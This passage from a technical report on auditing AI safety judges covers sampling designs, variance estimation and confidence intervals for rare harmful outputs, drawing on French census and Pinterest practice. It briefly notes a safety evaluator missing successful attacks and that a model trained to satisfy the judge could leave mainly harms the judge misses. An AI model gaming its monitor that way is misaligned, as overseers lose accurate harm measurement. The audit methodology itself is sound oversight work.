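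The score-based allocation gave better estimates for most systems but identified the best system less often. With 250 labels per system, it identified the best of the 19 systems in 97.2% of replays, compared with 99.1% for an even allocation. It had raised the error of the best system's estimate by 51%. A safety team comparing several models should check the precision for the models that might be best, as well as the average precision.

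### Equal-sized ranges and rare harm

None of Liu and colleagues' targets is a rare harm. The best AttributedQA system, for instance, had a 71% rate of supported answers, and human preferences between two answers are often fairly evenly split. Ten equal-sized ranges separate likely from unlikely cases well when outcomes are common, but they can hide most of the information in the judge's scores when outcomes are rare.

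In the version of the running example where the judge gives three possible scores, the top tenth of the log contains 10,000 outputs, but only 1,500 of them have a score of 1. The other 8,500 have a score of 0.5, and only 1.5% of those are harmful, which brings the harmful rate for the whole top range down to about 9%. Ten equal ranges would remove only 8% of the variance, compared with 42% for the flag alone. A team copying the design should give the flagged outputs their own range.

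### Comparison with active inference

Liu and colleagues also tested methods that choose individual items instead of setting how many to sample from each score range. On AttributedQA with 250 labels, a version of active statistical inference that stopped once it reached the label budget had a lower error than sampling evenly from ten score ranges for only seven of the 19 systems. The robust version described earlier did so for four.

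The second method did much better when Liu and colleagues compared it with the same procedure using equal probabilities, with a lower error for 18 of the 19 systems. Choosing uncertain items therefore usually helped within that procedure, but a simpler use of the scores usually worked even better. Differences in the number of labels don't explain this. The first method used about 245 labels on average and the second about 250, and adjusting for the actual numbers left the counts at seven and four.

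Chen and colleagues showed that the cube method beats independent draws, but they didn't compare it with the simpler design of taking a fixed number of labels from each range of predictions. Liu and colleagues didn't test the cube method. Nobody seems to have compared the two designs on the same judge scores, although the comparison matters to any team deciding whether to install special sampling software.

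### What a decisive replay would need

These experiments mainly need expert labels for outputs with low judge scores. In the running example, most of the variance that remains after balancing and good allocation comes from harms that the judge missed, so a dataset without those harms would overstate the benefit of any method that uses the judge.

Most labelled safety data don't meet this requirement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has human labels only for flagged outputs. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people labelled 600 responses to requests meant to elicit dangerous help. Of these, 400 came from two models and were split evenly between those an automated evaluator had called successful attacks and those it had not. Such a set is useful for testing the evaluator, which missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology and 11% in cybersecurity. But the even split makes harmful responses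 far more common than they would be in ordinary traffic.

Results from *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) suggest that using a stronger model in place of experts would leave many of the most important labels wrong. The paper examined ten outputs that people had labelled harmful after a safety judge had confidently passed them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine, though ten outputs are too few for a precise estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on outputs with uncertain scores, where it caught eight of nine harmful ones.

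The existing experiment of this kind closest to a harm audit is probably *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which concerns toxic comments in online conversations. It compared equal-probability sampling, stratified sampling and active inference on data with known labels. Its results mostly concern how often confidence intervals contain the true value, and it mainly estimates patterns within conversations, not overall rates. It also tested deliberately damaged scores by reversing them, randomising them or making them constant, and this test is worth copying.

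Labelling a suitable dataset would take a lot of expert time, but not an impossible amount. Suppose experts label 20,000 outputs drawn at random from real traffic, and about 200 of them (1%) are harmful. Each replay could draw 2,000 of these outputs and find 20 harmful ones on average, as in the running example. At two minutes per output, the labelling would take about 670 hours, not counting any second opinions. If only 0.1% of outputs were harmful, finding the same number of harmful ones would take ten times as long.

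Reviewers could instead label every flagged output and a random tenth of the rest, then rebuild the log using ten copies of each labeled unflagged output. In the running example, this would take about 11,350 reviews instead of 100,000. But reviewers would find only about 20 of the 200 missed harms, so estimates from the rebuilt log of how common such harms are and what scores they receive could be wrong.

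The replay should test each sampling method with both equal and unequal inclusion probabilities, so that the effect of balancing doesn't get mixed up with the effect of allocation. For each set of probabilities, it should compare at least three designs:

- independent draws, with the estimate corrected afterwards using a fitted weight
- a fixed number of outputs from each score range
- the cube method, first balancing on the same ranges and then adding harm categories, languages and the scores of other judges

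If the designs can balance only on the score ranges, the second and third should perform almost identically, so the experiment needs a log with several useful scores, not just one flag. The first two designs need few or no repeated draws because their variances can be calculated almost directly from the labels. The cube method needs repeated draws because, as Tillé and Wilhelm note, nobody can fully characterise the sampling design it generates.

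## Confidence intervals when few harmful outputs are found

A replay can measure a method's error by drawing thousands of samples, but a team running a real audit has to estimate the error from a single sample. Teams usually report the result as a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 estimated standard errors on either side of the estimated rate. Over repeated samples, 95% of these intervals should contain the true rate, and the percentage that actually do is called the coverage. If the estimated variance is too high, the interval will be too wide to show the precision gained by balancing, and if it is too low, the interval will miss the true rate too often.

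### Why the usual variance formula fails

Tillé and Wilhelm give the standard variance estimator for a Horvitz-Thompson estimate. For a rate, it is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k\in S}\sum_{l\in S}\frac{y_k\,y_l}{\pi_k\pi_l}\;\frac{\pi_{kl}-\pi_k\pi_l}{\pi_{kl}} ,$$

where $\pi_{kl}$ is the joint inclusion probability, the chance that outputs $k$ and $l$ are both in the sample (and $\pi_{kk}=\pi_k$). The estimator is unbiased if every pair has some chance of appearing together.

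When a sample is balanced on a single flag, the design is ordinary stratification, so the joint probabilities have a known formula. In the running example, two flagged outputs appear together with probability (30 × 29)/(1,500 × 1,499), or 0.000387, about 3% less than the 0.0004 that independent draws would give. There is no such formula when the cube method balances on numeric scores or overlapping categories. The joint probabilities can be estimated by counting pairs in simulated draws, but a given pair appears only about once in 2,500 draws, so measuring its probability to within 1% would take about 25 million draws.

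### Estimating the variance from residuals

Deville and Tillé's solution avoids joint probabilities. As Tillé describes it, the team regresses the sampled labels on the $p$ balancing variables and uses the squared residuals:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k\in S}c_k\,\frac{(y_k-\hat y_k)^2}{\pi_k^2},\qquad c_k=(1-\pi_k)\,\frac{n}{n-p}.$$

Here $\hat y_k$ is the regression's prediction for output $k$. The factor $n/(n-p)$ corrects for residuals being slightly too small when the regression is fitted to the same labels.

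Suppose the experts find harm in 16 of the 30 flagged outputs and 4 of the 1,970 unflagged ones. The squared residuals add up to 7.5 for the flagged outputs and 4.0 for the unflagged ones. The formula then gives a standard error of 0.168 percentage points, which matches the theoretical value.

These simple weights are less reliable when a group is very small. With 200 reviews, the sample contains three flagged outputs. The factor $n/(n-p)$ is then 200/198, but an unbiased estimate for a group of three requires a factor of 3/2. The estimated variance would be about 21% too low on average. Deville and Tillé's more complex weights, which come from solving a system of equations, give exactly 3/2 here, so they are the better choice for a team with small groups.

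### When the assumptions break down

Like the theoretical variance formula, this estimator assumes exact balance and a draw that is otherwise as random as possible.

A sorted file breaks the second assumption. In large French municipalities, census statisticians sort some addresses by number of dwellings before they apply the cube method, and Chauvet (2012), in *On a characterization of ordered pivotal sampling*, says the conditions for the variance formula clearly don't hold there. The same could happen in an audit. If the sample size is the only constraint and the algorithm works through the log in a fixed order, an inclusion probability of 0.02 makes it take one output from each successive block of 50. If the flagged outputs come first, the sample always contains exactly 30 of them, and the true standard error is about 0.168 points. But the residual formula, with sample size as its only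 balancing variable, would give about 0.220, so the team would underestimate its precision. Shuffling the log and balancing on the flag explicitly gives the same precision and a standard error that reflects it.

The landing phase, which decides whether the last few outputs are sampled, breaks the assumption of exact balance. Rubin and Chauvet (2024) measured the effect in *Construction d’un échantillonnage équilibré avec remise* by drawing 1,000 samples of 100 from simulated populations of 1,000. The table compares the actual variance of the estimated total with Deville and Tillé's approximation.

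| $R^2$ with the main balancing variable | Actual variance, flight phase only | Actual variance, full method | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.997 | 102 | 519 | 98.6 |
| 0.936 | 2,120 | 2,610 | 2,350 |
| 0.787 | 9,210 | 10,200 | 9,660 |
| 0.496 | 35,900 | 36,100 | 36,300 |

When the balancing variables predict the outcome almost perfectly, the true standard error is 2.3 times the approximate one. At an $R^2$ of 0.5, the difference is well within simulation error. Safety judges' scores explain less than half of the variance in labels when harm is rare, so the landing phase should rarely matter for an audit with a few balancing variables.

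### Martingales and the bootstrap

Breidt and Chauvet's alternative includes the landing phase. According to Tillé, they write the cube method as a sum of martingale differences, which are random steps that average zero regardless of the earlier steps. These steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add. In the flight phase, each step moves either $\lambda_1$ forwards or $\lambda_2$ backwards along a direction $u$. The distance moved has variance $\lambda_1\lambda_2$, so the step contributes $\lambda_1\lambda_2\,u_k u_l$ to the covariance between the selection of outputs $k$ and $l$. Adding these contributions over all the steps and averaging over simulated draws approximates the joint inclusion probabilities without using labels. The team can then use the standard formula with almost no bias.

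The bootstrap, which estimates variance by resampling the sample, is harder to apply because it would need balanced samples drawn with replacement, which the original cube method can't produce. One workaround, by Chauvet, builds an artificial population from the sample and draws new balanced samples from it. Rubin and Chauvet propose three versions of the cube method that sample with replacement, but they say more tests are needed before these are used for bootstrap intervals. The simplest version copies every unit $n$ times, which would expand the running example's log to 200 million entries.

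The main problem with rare harm, however, is that the sample may contain no harmful unflagged outputs. No bootstrap can solve this, because every resample will then contain none either.

### When the experts find no missed harm

The balanced sample with equal probabilities contains on average 4 of the 200 harmful outputs that the judge missed. Each has a 98% chance of being left out, so the chance of including none is about $0.98^{200}$, or 1.8%. If the sample contains none, all 1,970 unflagged labels are zero, so the residuals and the estimated variance for that group are also zero. The standard formula with exact joint probabilities also gives zero.

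With equal probabilities, finding no missed harm has a limited effect on the interval because the 30 flagged outputs contribute so much uncertainty. If 16 of them are harmful, the interval is 0.53% to 1.07%, which still contains the true rate of 1%. The effect is larger with the best allocation, where auditors read 289 flagged outputs and 1,711 unflagged ones. The larger flagged sample makes its part of the estimate precise, and the chance of finding no missed harm rises to 3%. When that happens, the estimate is about 0.8%, with an interval of only 0.72% to 0.88%, which excludes the true rate.

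Finding one missed harm is often not enough either. The next table gives the approximate coverage of ordinary 95% intervals, calculated from the probability of finding each possible number of missed harms.

| Design, 2,000 reviews | True standard error (points) | Missed harms found, on average | Chance of finding none | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 0.220 | 4.0 | 1.8% | 92% |
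| Equal probabilities, balanced on the flag | 0.168 | 4.0 | 1.8% | 94% |
| Best allocation, balanced on the flag | 0.113 | 3.5 | 3.0% | 90% |

The most precise design has the worst coverage. Almost all of its intervals that miss the true rate lie entirely below it. About 9% of all its intervals do so, when only 2.5% should. Underestimating the rate of harmful outputs is the more dangerous error in a safety audit.

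### Better intervals for rare harm

Exact bounds avoid the zero-variance problem because they don't use an estimated variance. Within a score group, every set of outputs of the chosen size is equally likely to be drawn, so the number of harmful ones found follows a hypergeometric distribution (which describes draws without replacement). The 95% upper limit is the largest number of harmful outputs the group could contain with at least a 5% chance of finding as few as the experts found. If the experts check 1,970 of the 98,500 unflagged outputs and find none harmful, the limit is 148. The binomial distribution, which ignores the size of the group, gives almost the same limit.

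The true number is 200, so even this limit is too low. A 95% limit is too low in up to 5% of samples, and about 2% of samples, like this one, contain no missed harms. The 99% limit would be 227. Reporting "at most 148" is still much less misleading than reporting zero with no uncertainty.

To get an interval for the whole log, the team can calculate a 97.5% interval for each of the two groups, then add the two lower ends and the two upper ends. Each interval fails at most 2.5% of the time, so the combined interval fails at most 5% of the time. With the best allocation and no missed harms found, this changes the interval from 0.72–0.88% to about 0.71–1.14%. In a more typical sample with three missed harms, it changes from 0.76–1.18% to about 0.74–1.45%. In the second case, the combined interval is about 70% wider than the ordinary one, a large loss of precision in exchange for guaranteed coverage.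 Part of the extra width comes from adding the two groups' worst cases, and a more careful combination could be narrower.

Dividing outputs into finer score groups makes it more common to find no harmful outputs in a group. In the three-score version of the example, the experts under the best allocation read only 1,034 of the 88,500 outputs that scored 0, so they would find none of that group's 50 harmful outputs in 56% of samples. The upper confidence limit for the group would then be about 250 harmful outputs, five times the true number. This design does have a lower standard error, 0.088 points, but the team usually couldn't show that from the sample.

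Liu and colleagues suggest merging groups that have few labels, or labeling more outputs in them, and then rechecking the coverage. Merging is simple when the groups have the same inclusion probability. Otherwise their outputs carry different weights, and the exact bounds no longer apply to the combined count. The team should also choose which groups to merge before seeing the labels, because choosing based on the labels would change the coverage.

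For the rarest harms, an audit may only be able to report an upper limit. If 2,000 outputs sampled with equal probability contain no unsafe advice on self-harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such advice is 0.15%. This is 40 times the rate that OpenAI's automated grader found for GPT-5.4. The audit could rule out a serious failure, but it couldn't detect a doubling of a rate as low as GPT-5.4's.

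### Measured coverage

Liu and colleagues also measured coverage in their replays with the 19 question-answering systems, using 250 labels per system. The table shows how often ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value under different rules for allocating the labels that remained after an evenly spread pilot. For these intervals, all labels within a score range were averaged together.

| Rule for the remaining labels | Coverage across the 19 systems |
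|---|---|
| Judge scores only | 93.75–95.08% |
| Half learned from the pilot, half equal rates | 92.17–94.02% |
| Half learned from the pilot, half judge scores | 88.09–93.54% |
| Learned from the pilot | 75.24–91.22% |

The third rule usually gave the more accurate estimates, so its poor coverage is easy to overlook.

One cause is bias from reusing the pilot labels in the estimate. If the pilot by chance finds no harmful outputs in a group, the learned rule assigns few further reviews there, and the pilot's zero keeps most of its weight. If the pilot finds unusually many, the rule assigns more reviews, which dilute the excess. The average estimate is therefore too low, because low estimates persist while high ones get corrected.

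The other cause is an unstable variance estimate. Liu and colleagues tested an unbiased estimator that fixes the pilot's weight in advance, but its coverage with the learned allocation was still 84.97–92.99%. Its estimated variance was correct on average to within 1% because a few very large estimates offset many that were too small, and the median estimate was only 55–75% of the true variance. When they used the true variance instead, coverage rose to 93.97–95.20%. The same problem occurs in the running example, where samples with few missed harms give intervals that are both too low and too narrow.

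Fixing the allocation in advance doesn't always prevent this. With 100 labels and an allocation based only on judge scores, coverage fell to 85.53% for the system whose judge was overconfident about its best-scoring answers.

Corrections fitted to few labels have a similar problem. Li tested PPI++, the regression correction with a fitted weight, for estimating the difference in success rates between two AI agents. On web tasks labelled by experts, its 95% intervals had 89.8% coverage with 20 audited tasks, 93.3% with 40 and 94.5% with 160. On coding tasks, coverage rose from 89.5% with 20 tasks to 94.4% with 160. Intervals based on the judge alone had only 77% coverage on the web tasks and 80% on the coding tasks.

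Li attributes the shortfall in small audits to tuning the weight on the same few labels. He recommends treating 40 tasks as a rough minimum, or tuning the weight on a separate pilot. He also recommends replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution. With 20 audited web tasks, this raised coverage from 89.8% to 91.5%.

A typical audit finds only three or four missed harms, usually fewer than the successes in even 40 of the web tasks, although an audit of 2,000 outputs is far larger than that minimum. A larger multiplier also can't help for a group where the audit finds no harms, because any multiple of zero is zero.

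## What statistical offices and content platforms do

Insee, the French statistical office, has drawn balanced samples with the cube method for more than twenty years. Pinterest uses risk scores every day to decide which content to check. An audit balanced on judge scores would combine the two techniques, and the two organisations' publications show what this would involve.

### The French census and master sample

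Until 1999, Insee counted the whole population at once every seven to nine years. Since 2004 it has spread the census over five years. It used the cube method to sort municipalities with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants into five groups, giving each municipality a one-in-five chance of joining any group. It counts one group in full each year. In larger municipalities it surveys about 8% of dwellings a year, from addresses also split into five groups. According to Tillé, Insee balanced on social and demographic figures from the previous census. According to UNECE (2006), Insee surveys the largest addresses in large municipalities in full over the five years to avoid cluster effects, and does the same for new addresses because it has no data on which to base a sample.

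Insee also keeps a master sample, a set of areas where its interviewers work for about ten years. Faivre describes the 2009 version in *Household Survey Sampling in the Annual Population Census*. Insee included 79 areas in the largest cities with certainty and drew 488 of the other 3,706 region by region. Larger areas had a higher chance of selection. According to Costa and Merly-Alpa, the main balancing variables were the number of main homes and the taxable income in each census group, and the number of main homes by type of area. The draw combined everything an audit would need: strata, unequal inclusion probabilities and numeric balancing variables.

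Deville and Tillé wrote in 2004 that balanced sampling had cut the variance in several Insee projects by 20% to 90% compared with simple random sampling, but they didn't break this down by project. *Tirages (spatialement) équilibrés* (Nicolas and Paliod, 2024) gives a more detailed comparison, based on 10,000 simulated draws of 305 areas out of 5,036 for the French part of the European Social Survey. The baseline fixed only the sample size, while the balanced design also balanced on variables for age and sex, income, housing and household type.

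| Estimated total | Used for balancing? | Standard error (baseline = 100) | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 25–34 | Yes | 9 | 99% |
| People living in houses | Yes | 11 | 99% |
| Wage earners | No | 33 | 89% |
| People receiving unemployment benefits | No | 65 | 58% |
| People below the poverty line | No | 14 | 98% |

The last three rows are the relevant ones, because an audit balances on scores to estimate a different quantity, the harmful-output rate. The result for poverty is so good because the team balanced on the number of people in the lowest income decile, which nearly determines the level of poverty.

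Gains this large are unlikely in an audit. An area's total covers thousands of people, so individual differences mostly cancel out and tax records predict the total well. An audit samples single outputs, each labeled 0 or 1, without this averaging. The table also leaves out the error from sampling people within the areas.

Two of Nicolas and Paliod's practical findings do apply to audits. The inclusion probability should come first in the list of balancing variables. When they put it last, about one draw in five missed the intended sample size by one area, because their version of the landing phase drops variables from the end of the list. Balancing on national totals also hardly helped with small regions. The standard error for the population of Brittany fell only from 100 to 91, but adding regional totals lowered it to 18 without making the national estimates worse. This supports balancing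 an audit on the flags within each language, as in the two-language example.

Insee's latest master sample also spreads the areas geographically. According to *The Nautile project of new French Master Sample*, this version needs 541 areas instead of 567 for the same accuracy. Insee switched to a better list of dwellings at the same time, so the reduction can't be attributed to balancing alone.

### Choosing which electricity records to keep

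Électricité de France, the French power company, had a problem closer to that of sampling from an output log. Its new meters record each household's consumption continuously, which produces too much data to archive. Tillé reports that Alain Dessertaine used balanced sampling to select the households whose records the company would keep.

In *Comparison of different sample designs and construction of confidence bands*, Cardot, Dessertaine and colleagues (2014) tested several designs on 15,069 meters with half-hourly readings. They estimated the average consumption curve for one week from samples of 1,500 meters, knowing every meter's average consumption in the previous week. The table gives the mean squared error over 10,000 draws.

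| Design | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 40.5 |
| Simple random sample, corrected by regression | 8.3 |
| Probabilities proportional to past consumption, cube method | 7.1 |
| Ten strata based on average past consumption, best allocation | 6.5 |
| Ten strata based on the past consumption curve, best allocation | 5.8 |

Every design that used past consumption cut the error by about 80% or more, because a household's consumption is almost proportional to what it was the week before. No judge score in the studies of safety judges predicts rare harm nearly as well as past consumption predicts current consumption.

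The cube method's only constraint in this test was the sample size, but with these probabilities, fixing the size also balances the sample on past consumption. Stratifying on the same information still did slightly better. The test therefore shows that the cube method works on machine-generated records, but gives no reason to prefer it to stratification when there is only one score.

### Which conditions an output log shares

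Costa and Merly-Alpa recommend balanced sampling for the first stage of a survey, or when nonresponse will be low, because missing answers upset the balance. Refusals don't arise when the sampled units are municipalities, electricity meters or logged outputs. The audit team also has an automated-judge score for every output before it draws the sample.

Some labels may still be missing, for example because a user deleted the conversation before an expert could read it. If 3 of the 30 flagged outputs in the running example have no label, the other 27 represent only 1,350 flagged outputs instead of 1,500. Calibration can restore the total, but it assumes that the missing outputs resemble the labelled ones, which is doubtful if experts skipped the hardest cases.

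The judge may also fail to score some outputs, perhaps because they are too long. These outputs resemble Insee's new addresses, about which nothing is known in advance. The team can give them their own balancing variable and a fairly high inclusion probability.

If a company stores only a random part of its traffic, the cube method matches the totals of the stored part, which may differ from those of all the traffic. From 2009, Insee similarly chose survey households from the latest annual census, which was itself a sample. Chauvet, in *On variance estimation for the French Master Sample*, examines how to estimate the variance when one sample depends on another in this way.

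### How Pinterest samples by risk score

Pinterest measures prevalence, the share of a day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. In the system that Dobi and colleagues describe, each piece of content gets a weight

$$w_k = C_k\,(s_k^{\gamma}+\epsilon),$$

where $C_k$ is its number of views and $s_k$ is a risk score from an existing safety model. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly the draw favours risky content, and the small constant $\epsilon$ gives everything some chance of selection. Content without a score gets a stand-in such as the day's median. Pinterest uses $\gamma = 1$ and draws between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day, depending on the policy. A language model labels them, and the estimator divides each item's contribution by its selection probability.

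Over a year of daily use on three policies, the share of violations in these samples was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times the share in samples drawn by views alone. A higher share of violations does not guarantee a more precise estimate, however. In a simulation with 300,000 items, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At $\gamma = 4$, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma = 1$ because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

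The best exponent depends on the scale of the scores. In the simulation, violations scored 0.8 on average and other content 0.2, so $\gamma = 1$ favoured violations only mildly. With a calibrated judge in the running example, $\gamma = 1$ would reproduce the earlier design in which the experts read all 1,500 flagged outputs. With $\gamma = 1/2$, they would read about 400 of them, and if the sample were also balanced on the flag, the variance would be only 2% above the minimum.

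Dobi and colleagues describe no balancing constraint except a fixed sample size, so the number of high-scoring items still varies by chance from sample to sample. Pinterest uses the scores again after labelling. For its product experiments, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, 2026) divide content into score ranges and use the daily labels to estimate the share of each range that belongs to a category. They then apply those shares to the views in each experiment, which is a form of post-stratification. In about 300 checks, the method's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. Some misses are expected because the direct estimate has its own sampling error.

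### When a language model supplies the labels

Random sampling protects Pinterest's estimate from errors in the risk score, but not from errors in the labels. Pinterest is estimating the share of views that the language model would label as violating, and a larger sample only narrows the interval around that share. Xu and colleagues' checks can't reveal labelling errors, because the same model labelled both sides of the comparison.

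Before launching a measurement, Pinterest therefore compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, it sends a random part of each day's sample to people to keep checking the model. Dobi and colleagues report that, in relative terms, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and its F1 score within about 0.5%. In a separate test on two policies, a majority vote of three language models had F1 scores 1.8 and 0.6 points below those of a single trained reviewer.

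Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure, and corrects it once the labeller's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. If the measured rate is 1%, the figure stays uncorrected until the false-positive rate reaches about 0.1%. The estimate could then be about 0.1 percentage points too high, nearly as much as the standard error of 0.113 points for the best design in the running example. Confirming with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% would take at least about 3,000 checks of harmless outputs. That is more than the audit's whole budget, so the checks make sense only if the labeller will be used for many audits.

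### Outputs from the same conversation or user

An expert often has to read a whole conversation to judge one reply, so it is tempting to draw conversations and label every output in them. Insee concentrates its interviews in a few areas for a similar reason, to save travel. The drawback is that outputs in one conversation tend to have the same label. If every conversation has $m$ outputs and the correlation between labels in the same conversation is $\rho$, the variance is roughly

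$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

times that of drawing the same number of outputs separately. With five outputs per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, it triples. The standard error of a random audit of 2,000 outputs would rise from 0.22 to 0.38 percentage points, which would more than cancel the gain from balancing on the flag. A team that draws outputs one at a time avoids this problem, even if the log is full of long conversations.

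If the team draws conversations, it can balance them on their numbers of outputs and flags, much as Insee balances areas on their number of homes. If it draws whole accounts, and one automated account produced 5,000 of the 100,000 outputs, the estimate would depend heavily on whether that account was selected. The team can instead include the account for certain and draw a random sample of its outputs.

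Some questions are about users, such as what share of them received at least one harmful output. Answering these requires sampling users and then searching each user's outputs. Dobi and colleagues suggest a two-stage design of this kind for Pinterest but leave it for future work.

### Repeating the audit as the judge and model change

A fixed sample becomes less balanced as the population changes. Insee had balanced its small-municipality census groups on data from 1999. *Pour les enquêtes auprès des ménages, l'Insee rénove ses échantillons* (Sillard, Faivre and colleagues, 2020) reports that, after about twenty years of demographic change, surveys based on these groups generally had a mean squared error 2 to 20 times as high as that of surveys drawn from a complete list.

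An audit could have the same problem much sooner if the team picked a balanced panel of users once and kept reusing it. Drawing a new sample for each audit avoids this, and although the judge has to score the new log, it takes no extra expert time.

Teams can also manage a change of judge. When Pinterest updates its risk model, it runs the measurement with both the old and the new scores and checks that the two estimates agree within sampling error. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, moderate deterioration in the scores widened the intervals by 27% and severe deterioration by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. If an audit's estimate jumps after a change of judge alone, the team should look for a mistake in the weights or for experts who have seen the scores.

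The effect of a change to the model can be harder to measure if the change relies on the judge. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, Pinterest filtered out content with high scores in two categories. The score-based method estimated that the prevalence of these categories fell by 27% and 36%, while direct labelling gave 19% and 24%. Chance could explain the gaps, but the score-based method also assumes that each score range contains the same share of the category as before. A filter can change that share by letting in replacements that score just below the cut-off. Similarly, if a developer trains a model to satisfy the judge, the remaining harms could be mostly those that the judge misses.

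Expert audits are also much less sensitive to change than Pinterest's system, which can usually detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% of the prevalence. In the running example, two audits with the best allocation and balancing would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.45 percentage points, or nearly half the rate. Two simple random audits would have the same chance of detecting a change of about 0.87 points.

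### Drawing a second sample from the same log

Samples from different monthly logs can't overlap because the logs contain different outputs, but a team may want a second sample from the same log, for instance to give another group of experts outputs that nobody has read yet. If the first sample was balanced with equal inclusion probabilities, the remaining outputs are balanced too, and the team can draw from them directly. Insee relies on this property to form its five census groups.

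With unequal probabilities, the property fails. Output $k$ stays in the remainder with probability $1-\pi_k$, so the remainder is balanced if

$$\sum_{k\notin S}\frac{x_k}{1-\pi_k}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}x_k .$$

Tillé points out that this doesn't follow from balance in the first sample. Rearranging the equation shows that the first sample must also be balanced on $x_k\pi_k/(1-\pi_k)$. When all the probabilities are equal, this quantity is a multiple of $x_k$, so the condition holds automatically. Otherwise, a team that expects to need a second sample can add the quantity as a balancing variable. The difference matters most for outputs that were very likely to enter the first sample.

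Insee ran into this problem when some regions asked for extra areas after it had drawn a master sample. It later coordinated the selection of its new master sample and its labour force sample. Merly-Alpa, Vincent and colleagues report that balancing both at once required special variables.

Tillé describes a simpler solution for two samples with the same inclusion probabilities, when every probability is below one half. The team first draws a balanced sample of twice the size, using probabilities $2\pi_k$. It then splits that sample with a second balanced draw, which gives each output an equal chance of going into either part. Both parts are balanced on the original variables. In the running example, the highest probability under the best allocation is 0.19, so the team could draw 4,000 outputs, send 2,000 to the experts and keep the rest in reserve.
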